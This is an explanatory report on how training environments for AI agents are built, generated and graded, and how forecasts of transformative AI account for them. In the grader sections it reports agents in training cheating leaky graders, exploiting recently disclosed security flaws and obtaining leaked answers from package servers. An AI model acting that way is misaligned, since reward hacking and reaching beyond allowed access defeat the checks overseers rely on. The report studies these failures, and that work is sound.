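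The comparison used bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 300 environments from each source. The generated ones came from SWE-smith, which plants bugs in real software projects. The system turned attempts by the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, into 15 short written skills, such as running the failing test before and after a fix. It then gave the model relevant skills as instructions for new tasks, without retraining it.

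The model solved 47.7% of the held-out tasks without these skills, 50.4% with skills from generated environments, 52.1% with skills from the original environments, and 54.8% with skills from adapted environments. Generated environments therefore gave about 60% of the benefit of the original ones, and adapted environments gave about 160%.

The gap between real and generated environments may be due to chance. In another comparison by the same team, repeated runs typically differed by about two percentage points, and the generated environments came out slightly ahead of the originals (50.1% against 49.9%). The budgets also matched only in the number of environments. Adapting an environment takes extra attempts to diagnose the model's weakness and test the change, and only the adapted environments targeted what the model did badly at the time.

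Huang and colleagues did retrain a model in a smaller experiment, using reinforcement learning on household chores and online shopping. Compared with the original environments, adapted ones raised the average success rate from 85.5% to 88.4% on chores and from 66.0% to 67.4% on shopping. The experiment included no generated environments, so it cannot show how they compare with real ones when a model's parameters change. The safest conclusion is that adapting a good environment can be worth more than generating another ordinary one. Adaptation also makes human-built environments more valuable, because each one can be reused as the model improves.

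### What developers disclose

Most public detail about the use of generated environments to train leading models comes from Chinese developers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives unusually exact counts of the tasks DeepSeek used to train agents.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | From existing material |
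| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | From existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

Only about 5% of the tasks were generated from start to finish, and these were spread over 1,827 environments, an average of two to three tasks each. AI also helped build some of the "real" tasks. For the bug-fixing tasks, an AI agent installed the software and set up the tests, using problems and fixes that programmers had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

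To make the general tasks, an agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for using it. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solves it and another program that checks the solution. The agent made the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary. One example task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a given plan does.

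DeepSeek also trained a version of the model on only the few thousand generated tasks. This version improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, with tools that had not appeared in training. A version trained only in real search and coding environments did not improve on those tests.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published nine months later, makes a much stronger claim. After the initial training on text and images, DeepSeek used standard training methods and put almost all its effort into generating data and environments. The paper attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage to improvements in the data and environments. It adds that such improvements currently bring a much larger return at this stage than new algorithms.

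This supports the view that environments are holding models back, at least at DeepSeek. But the claim covers only the later stages of training, and the company had also changed the model's design and its initial training data. Scores kept rising as DeepSeek used more computation for reinforcement learning. Separating the effect of environments from that of computation would require an experiment that held computation fixed and varied only the environments.

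Alibaba's Qwen team has reported some measured gains in coding. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes making tasks from past changes to GitHub projects, and by planting bugs in working code and writing matching bug reports. *SWE-Universe* (2026) turns real software projects into environments on a very large scale. Reinforcement learning in these environments raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a bug-fixing test that covers several programming languages. Qwen's flagship model scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after the same kind of training.

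Developers use the word "environment" loosely, which makes their counts hard to compare. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), for example, treats everything outside the model's own output as the environment. ClawEnvKit counts 1,040 environments, which in this report's terms are 1,040 tasks built on 15 simulated services.

### Many tasks, few worlds

Those 15 services illustrate a common weakness. A generator can write endless tasks for an email program, but an agent may soon learn all it can from that program. He and colleagues found that new worlds help more than new variants or tasks. *EnvFactory* reports that its last ten environments helped less than earlier ones and suggests overlapping tools and tasks as one reason. In *EnvScaler*, a model's scores rose more slowly after the first 20 environments.

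Defenders of automated generation can argue that checking is often easier than solving, so a developer can generate far more environments than it needs and keep the best. This works well for removing obvious duplicates, since comparing two descriptions costs a fraction of a cent. EnvScaler discards near-copies before it writes any code.

Repetition is harder to detect when environments differ in subject but share a structure. For example, the same language model may write both a library and a car rental firm as a list of items, a list of customers and a rule about late returns. Methods for checking whether an environment works are well established, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), but research on how to measure diversity, complexity and realism lags behind.

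The danger with generated environments is that they resemble each other, and deliberately mixing kinds of task partly remedies this. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* compares 20,000 generated problems of one kind with 20,000 spread over four kinds. The mixture gave better results on mathematics tests, which neither set had prepared the model for. There is also some evidence that it matters little whether the environments resemble the eventual job. In the EnvScaler experiments, training on the half of the environments most like the final test gave about the same score as training on the half least like it.

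### When the grader is wrong

A bad grader can do more harm than a dull task, because it may teach a model to cheat, as the leaks in Xiaomi's environments could. A program that mishandles 15 of its 100 test calls would still pass EnvScaler's threshold.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) shows how much filtering environments for quality can improve training. Researchers kept about 30% of an existing collection of command-line environments and trained models of four sizes on them in nearly the same way as before. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on one test and 30% larger on another than with the full collection, so the discarded environments had evidently been useless or harmful.

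Checking helps here too, up to a point. For coding tasks, a computer can quickly run the before-and-after check that Reflection applied to its tests. DeepSeek's 2026 process goes further. One AI agent decides whether a project can run in a container and whether a program could grade the work. Another builds the environment and removes any traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads the attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its grader, and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. The company also re-examines tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because each run produces new evidence of flaws.

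But writing a grader is harder than checking a solution, because a grader has to be right about every attempt a model might make, including attempts to exploit it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents in training used recently disclosed security flaws and obtained leaked answers from servers that supply software packages. An inspector that had read a few dozen honest attempts would probably not have foreseen either exploit.

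Checks are also less independent than they look when the same model writes the task, the solution and the check. In DeepSeek's 2025 method, if the solution program fails the checking program, the agent may change either one until the solution passes. If the agent misunderstood its own task, it can write a wrong solution and a wrong check that accepts it. Having a different model attempt the task might reveal the error, but only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

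### Tasks harder than their maker can solve

A model can write tasks that are too hard for it to solve reliably, so training on its own tasks need not soon stop helping. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a test on a sample of 50 of the generated general tasks. The model that had made them succeeded in 12% of single attempts, and GPT-5, the best of the other models tested, succeeded in 62%.

This is possible because a generator can start from the answer. A model that plants a bug already has its location, while the model in training has to search the whole project for it. When a task is made from a real software change, a programmer has already solved the problem, so the generator only has to turn it into a task. For the trip to Hangzhou, the generator can begin with an easy request and add conditions one at a time, adjusting the solution each time.

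The model's ability still limits how hard the generated tasks can be. DeepSeek kept a task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks but also possible ones well beyond the model's ability. The limit rises as the model improves, so a developer can train on one batch, use the better model to generate a harder batch, and repeat. DeepSeek now trains its models to build tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness.

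The argument does not hold for work that human experts struggle to grade, such as choosing a research direction or a business strategy. A model can easily write such a task, but no short program can grade the result, and an AI judge is no more reliable than a human one. Checking the work may be no easier than doing it, and generating a million tasks would mostly produce more grading errors.

AI-generated environments could still provide much of what a model needs to practice the engineering side of AI research, where a program can measure the result, but much less of what it needs to develop research taste.

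### The need for real software

Nearly all these methods start with something people made. EnvScaler uses existing tasks, Reflection and Qwen use past changes to real code, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) collects software interfaces from public directories and material from GitHub. If this material runs out, the generators might produce only variations on it.

For coding, this is a distant problem. DeepSeek started with millions of reported problems and their fixes, and programmers add more every day. Developers can also get more use out of environments they have already verified, as IQuest-Q1's process does by rewriting their tasks, making them harder and planting new bugs.

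The problem is more serious for work that leaves no public record. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for engineering, notes that training data for scientific and industrial work remains scarce. To generate environments for the semiconductor industry, its developers had experts review real work situations, then used those situations as seeds. This takes much less of the experts' time than working on thousands of finished tasks, but someone still has to find willing experts in each industry.

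DeepSeek bases some of its training environments on records that employees and outside partners voluntarily share after using its latest model in their everyday work. It imitates the tools in those records and turns reported failures into new tasks. A company with many business customers could do this for many occupations if the customers agreed to share their data.

Invented worlds may reduce the need for real ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained in entirely fictional but consistent worlds got better at searching for real information. This makes sense for a general skill such as search, because the same method works on different facts. But a generator can only check that an invented hospital is consistent, not that it resembles a real one, so checking offers little help if the goal is to learn how hospitals really schedule operations. *EnvScaler* acknowledges that its environments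 may differ from real systems in their business logic and that they leave out ordinary problems such as slow connections.

### When models could build environments unaided

In September 2025, Greenblatt guessed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours (about three working days) before it could build good environments mostly by itself, with people only making suggestions. He based this on his guess that engineers take a few days to build a new class of environments. He expected models to reach this level in perhaps three years, around 2028. A simple extrapolation of the trend also implied that by then models would complete half of the month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check.

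Greenblatt was very unsure of these figures. He did not expect progress to jump when models crossed the threshold, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone, and this help would grow gradually.

DeepSeek's experience a year later fits this picture fairly well. Building environments is part of an AI laboratory's research, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes agents that produce coding tasks in bulk, from choosing a project to repairing a faulty grader. The paper also calls its model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect". People still designed the process and decided what kinds of work it should cover. The agents made new tasks of a familiar kind, whereas Greenblatt's threshold concerns a new class of environments, such as the first good simulation of an accountant's month-end work.

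His threshold may be too demanding in one respect, because a generator can fail often if something catches the failures, whereas an engineer who builds an environment has to get everything right. If an attempt costs $1 and one in five succeeds, a good environment still costs a negligible $5 on average. DeepSeek's process also divides the work among several agents, so no agent has to complete three days' work without a mistake.

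This works only if the inspection is very good. Suppose an inspector accepts 95% of good environments and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. About 1% of the accepted environments are bad if the builder succeeds 80% of the time, but about 17% are bad if it succeeds only 20% of the time. An unreliable builder therefore needs a far better inspector. The worst mistakes, such as a loophole that no one has yet exploited, are the hardest to catch.

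The length of the tasks a model can complete may be a poor guide to when it can build environments alone, because those tasks usually come with a clear goal and a reliable test, and creating a reliable test is the main difficulty in building an environment. A more direct measure would be the share of accepted environments in which a stronger model later finds a flaw. DeepSeek's repeated audits should produce this figure, and a steady fall from one model to the next would be good evidence that people were becoming unnecessary for building environments.

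## How forecasts of transformative AI account for environments

The best-known quantitative forecasts of transformative AI project how fast computing power and algorithms will improve, but have no separate term for environments. They either assume that environments will keep pace or leave readers to lower the probabilities themselves if they expect environments to lag.

### The input missing from Cotra's forecast

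Cotra's report estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative model. She acknowledges that her probabilities should be somewhat lower because datasets and environments might not be ready by then, but she does not specify how much lower.

In an online discussion of the report, a commenter who had built tests for language models argued that this could be a bigger bottleneck than computation. GPT-3 could use more computation because the internet supplied a huge amount of text and predicting the next word was an obvious task. If that approach stopped working, developers would not know what to train on next. The only upper bound the commenter could offer was the entire history of life on Earth. They also doubted that existing text contained enough information to teach a model physics, and said researchers had no good way to check.

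Another commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on the computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on environments, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The critic suspected a selection effect, in which most familiar datasets were easy to buy because people built the easy ones first.

The second commenter also argued that developers need good environments for only one transformative task. If so, a lack of environments causes a delay only if it affects every such task. A third participant doubted that many such tasks exist. They argued that if automating any one of five or more independent tasks would transform the world, transformative events should have been more common in history. But they thought automating science and engineering might be enough, and much of that work leaves digital records a model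 could learn from.

This third participant found the objection about environments one of the most compelling criticisms of the report, yet broadly accepted its dates. The participant reasoned that companies were concentrating on computation because it was the scarce input at the time. If computation became plentiful and environments held up progress, money and researchers would move to environments, and the researchers would have decades to solve the problem. Dozens of companies now sell environments, so the prediction about effort has come true. It is still unclear whether more effort can produce good environments for work that nobody knows how to grade.

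Cotra gave a 10% chance that no amount of computation would be enough with the methods of 2020, and the second commenter attributed about half of this to missing data and environments. Anyone who thinks 25% is more realistic can enter that in Cotra's spreadsheet. For example, if the forecast gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by some year, and the necessary environments are missing in a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise arrive by then, the chance falls to 37.5%. This calculation assumes that the missing environments never arrive. If they arrived five years late, transformative AI would only be delayed in those cases.

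### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of growth in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient, whereas Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She based the 30% mainly on a study of image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the forecast.

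An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research, which moved the median to 2043. When Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates in Davidson's version, the date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

Progress was therefore faster than Cotra expected, although missing environments should have slowed it. Data and environments could still have been important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data. If so, the number Cotra got most wrong includes improvements in data, the input her critic thought she had neglected. The critic would have been right that data mattered a great deal, but wrong to expect it to hold progress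 back in these years.

The record so far tests Cotra's growth rates. It cannot yet show whether her estimates of the computation required were right, or whether developers with that much computation will also have the environments they need.

### Better environments as part of the trend

Forecasts that extrapolate past progress already include whatever better environments contributed, as Greenblatt pointed out in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He was answering people who thought companies had spent heavily on reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that models would suddenly improve much faster once companies bought good ones.

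Greenblatt replied that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, most of which look to the people working on them like the start of a jump. Companies are always moving effort to whatever looks most promising, so any effort they move to environments comes from other work that was probably almost as useful. He counted perhaps two advances in 20 years big enough to break the trend: training deep neural networks at large scale, and training large models to predict text.

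He also roughly estimated that if companies had been making serious mistakes in their training runs, fixing them might help as much as a fourfold increase in computation. By his estimate, that is only about half a year of progress.

For the same reason, the difficulty of building environments does not by itself imply a delay. But Greenblatt also wrote that progress would have slowed without continual advances, so the trend will continue only if environments keep improving or something else compensates if they don't.

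If improvements in environments supplied a quarter of recent progress and then stopped, while everything else continued as before, four years' worth of progress would take five years and four months. If they had supplied half, it would take eight years. Nobody knows the real share, and this calculation assumes that each source of progress contributes independently of the others. If more computation is of little use without more environments, progress would slow further each year.

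In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt argued that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and had used large amounts of AI labor to build them, and that hiring more experts had mattered less. He thought AI systems would not be much worse at AI research without the last two doublings of expert-made data. On this view, a limited number of experts would not stop the supply of environments from growing.

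Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, thought that models had become so good at coding largely because environments captured the judgment of experts. As evidence that this was valuable, he cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for the environment company Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only 1.5% of GDP.

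If companies can buy as much data as they want at the going price, the small share of spending that goes to data implies that slightly more or less data would make little difference. But that small share is poor evidence about what would happen if the supply of data stayed flat for five years while computation grew a thousandfold. Patel also pointed out that companies may spend less on data partly because it is harder to scale up.

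To help settle the disagreement, Greenblatt suggested comparing a model trained with 2026 methods and very little expert help to one trained with 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. He expected the first model to do quite well.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought found that a lack of data, including environments, could slow AI down in different ways at three stages. In the first stage, companies keep scaling up their models until AI can do AI research. In the second, AI improves its own software very quickly while the amount of computation stays roughly constant, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

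A long delay is most plausible in the first stage, partly because companies have little data on research taste. If skills continue to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may need separate environments for most of the work in AI research. Greenblatt thinks decisions about very large experiments will be the hardest part to train, because researchers get only a few attempts at them. But he expects practice on many small experiments to transfer well enough, and thinks AI will fully automate AI research around 2031. Forethought leaves open how long this stage will take.

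The second stage begins roughly when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Together they might provide ten times as much intellectual labor as before. If labor accounts for about half of software progress and computation for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of 10), and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

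Two things would then make progress slower than it would otherwise be. First, new techniques would make old training material less useful. Models understand today's neural networks partly because they were trained on millions of human-written explanations and programs. When AI invents a replacement, it will have to produce similar material for its successors, because a short paper won't be enough until they can learn well from a few examples.

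The other difficulty is that AI eventually runs out of human work to learn from. Today, a company can build an environment where a model has to recreate a complicated program that people have written. To get much better than people, the model needs tasks that call for better programs than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI can make such tasks, but expects this to be harder than using existing programs.

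Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a major problem at this stage, because software progress reduces the computation and data needed for a given ability, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. In its example without these problems, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one month. With them, the first step would take six months and the second six weeks, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate.

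Forethought expects the third stage to take about a year in competitive industries, if a learning algorithm developed on computers also works for real jobs.

### Whether the handicap is equal at every step

Forethought's conclusion that progress will keep accelerating depends on each step being slowed by about the same proportion. Let r be the length of the second step divided by the length of the first, before any handicap. If data problems multiply their lengths by h₁ and h₂, then:

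new ratio = r × h₂ ÷ h₁

If the handicaps are equal, they cancel out. In Forethought's example, the second step would take a quarter as long as the first without handicaps (r = 0.25), and both handicaps are 1.5. Progress would stop accelerating only if the second handicap rose to 6, which seems unlikely. But if r were 0.8, a second handicap just 25% larger than the first would be enough to stop the acceleration.

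Acceleration may well be that weak, or absent. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly AI could speed up AI research by choosing better experiments to run, with no extra computation or improvement in coding. In the median case, each doubling of the speedup takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. These include 17% of all simulations in which each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before, and about 21% in which progress accelerates more gently. In the gentler cases, a handicap that grew by 43% per doubling would be enough to end the acceleration. The AI Futures Project measures progress differently from Forethought, so the comparison is rough.

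Forethought expects equal handicaps because, once AI is better than people, human work is equally unavailable at every later step. This seems right, but replacing that work may not be equally hard each time. Tasks may get longer and take more time to grade, and graders may have to withstand models that are better at cheating. Human experts can also help build environments early in the explosion but will have less to offer later.

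Other changes would make the handicap smaller. Once models learn well from little data, every later technique becomes easier to teach. Better models should also build better environments. Forethought adds that approaching the limits of human expertise may already be slowing companies a little each year. If so, past trends include that slowdown, and progress could accelerate more than expected once AI passes those limits. Forethought also notes that data is already close to expert quality in many areas. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

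It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming an equal handicap, but no one has measured it. The handicap matters little if progress would otherwise accelerate strongly, but a great deal if progress would barely accelerate.

Others expect a much larger slowdown. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organization GovAI, argues that many small delays would add up to several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks AI would first need months of recordings, the first attempt to use them would fail, and developers would then have to work out how to learn from this new kind of data. Davidson, who works at Forethought, however, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way."

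Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, gave a present-day example. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs top experts at attacking AI systems, and there are very few of them. His business benefits if customers think such expertise is scarce, but the scarcity is plausible for narrow specialties. TSMC is a better example of a delay in the wider economy than in a software intelligence explosion, since the explosion would not need new chips. Reed also thinks that research skills depend on knowledge nobody has written down, a point that applies directly to the first two stages.

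### What current timeline models include

Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), links AI investment to automation and economic growth. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective computation, and a formula converts effective computation into the share of work AI can do. The model has no term for data or environments. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation that could make the model's predicted dates too early, especially for tasks that require physical experiments, and suggests adding data as a second input that computation cannot fully replace. With its median settings, the model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

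A user who expects a shortage of environments can approximate one by raising the amount of computation needed for full automation or by slowing the improvement of software. Neither adjustment represents a shortage well. With a higher requirement, enough chips would still make full automation possible, whereas more chips might not relieve a real shortage.

The AI Futures Project's model also lacks a data term and instead assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. That assumption is reasonable if, as Epoch AI suspects, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. But the model cannot represent a future in which algorithms keep improving while environments do not.

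Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, corrected for this by judgment. His version of the model put the median date for an "automated coder" in late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, so this milestone comes well before transformative AI. Lifland made the change mainly to account for unknown errors the model might contain and possible data bottlenecks. He thought modeling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", so data probably accounts for less than the full year and a half.

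The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added new ways to estimate the date but kept the assumption about data, and Lifland kept his reservation.

One of the new methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies, and it is simple enough to show how a slowdown in environments would affect the forecast date. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes these programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If a shortage of environments made each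 doubling take seven and a half months, the total would be 32 months, a delay of 11 months. If each took ten months, the delay would be 21 months.

These delays are hypothetical, but environments matter to the forecast. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that larger versions of existing systems could plausibly automate nearly all AI research if companies trained them in far more varied environments, many with much longer tasks. He meant increases of several orders of magnitude. The forecasting model doesn't account for whether anyone is on course to build such environments.

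### A worked illustration

How much a slower supply of environments delays progress depends largely on how well computation can replace them. The following illustration uses invented growth rates. Let C be the amount of computation and E the supply of good environments, both starting at 1. A standard formula from economics combines them into a single measure of useful training:

useful training = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

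The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If it is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and useful training is their average. If it is 1, useful training is the square root of C × E. If it is zero, useful training equals the smaller input, and any excess of the other adds nothing.

If computation and environments both grow fourfold a year, a 64-fold increase in useful training takes three years, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If computation still grows fourfold but environments only double, then at an elasticity of 1, useful training grows about 2.8-fold a year (√(4 × 2)), and the same increase takes four years.

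The table gives the number of years in three cases. In the third, AI speeds up the building of environments. Their supply initially doubles once a year, and each doubling of useful training raises that rate by 0.25 doublings per year.

| Elasticity | Environments double each year | Environments stop growing | AI speeds up building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.2 |
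| 0.5 | 5 | Never | 3.3 |
| 0 | 6 | Never | 3.7 |

Slow growth in the supply of environments delays the goal by between five months and three years, and it could prevent the goal altogether if the supply stops growing. With a fixed supply and an elasticity of 0.5, useful training can never exceed twice its starting level, no matter how many chips a company buys. Greenblatt's point that environments are already part of the trend doesn't rule this out, because the trend depends on environments continuing to improve.

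Equal weights probably exaggerate the importance of environments today, because companies spend much more on computation. If environments had a weight of 10%, the 64-fold increase would take 3.2 years at an elasticity of 1, and 3.5 years at 0.5. But when the elasticity is below 1, the slower input matters more as it falls further behind. With the same 10% weight and an elasticity of 0.5, a 4,096-fold increase would take 8.7 years instead of six. A shortage that adds six months to the next three years of progress could therefore add nearly three years to six years of progress, which supports Patel's comparison with oil.

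### When AI builds the environments

In the illustration, help from AI removes most of the delay, but the result depends on how strong the feedback is. If each doubling of useful training added only an eighth of a doubling to the yearly growth of environments, the increase would take 3.6 years at an elasticity of 1 and 4.5 years at zero. This weaker feedback would still remove about half of the delay at zero elasticity.

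The feedback could also make progress faster than the existing trend. Greenblatt accepted in 2025 that models that build their own training environments could accelerate progress, as could models that do AI research. He expected the effect to be hard to see in overall progress. By August 2026, he thought AI labor was already contributing more to environments than human labor. If he is right, recent trends already include much of AI's contribution, and a forecast should add an acceleration only if that contribution is likely to grow faster than before.

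Building environments with AI also uses computation that could otherwise train models. Transformer reports guesses that companies spend about 20% of their computation on generating data. If a company moved 20% of its training computation to building environments, and its total computation grew fourfold a year, its training computation would return to its previous level in about two months. That delay is worth accepting if the resulting environments are useful.

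A more serious problem is that the illustration counts only good environments. McIntyre warns that building too quickly produces "slop". A model that makes ten times as many variants of an email program has not increased E tenfold, because models learn more from new worlds than from new variants. The feedback should also be much weaker for work that is hard to grade, such as choosing research directions.

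### Measured and guessed numbers

Growth in computation is the best-measured quantity in these forecasts. Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold a year comes from data on actual chips, spending and training runs. The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year also comes from real models, but better data may account for most of that improvement.

Evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers is less consistent. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the average reported speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. An experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this understates the true speedup because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 times is a judgment based on several such sources.

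The numbers that matter most for environments are guesses. Nobody has published a measure of how fast the supply of good environments is growing, how well computation can replace them, or how much faster AI makes building them. The ratios of 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 for spending on computation and data are Greenblatt's rough estimates, and Forethought's 50% handicap is only an example.

Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, are working on an experiment that could replace one of these guesses. They are training models on the best data from 2026 with the best methods of each year since 2019, and then on each year's data with today's best methods. The results should show how much of past progress came from data and how much from algorithms.

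A similar experiment could measure how well computation substitutes for environments. Developers could train otherwise identical models in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 environments, using three amounts of computation for each number of environments, and test them all on unfamiliar work. If extra computation helped the models trained in 100 environments almost as much as those trained in 10,000, a slow supply of environments would cause little delay. If it helped only the models trained in many environments, the lower rows of the table would be the better guide.
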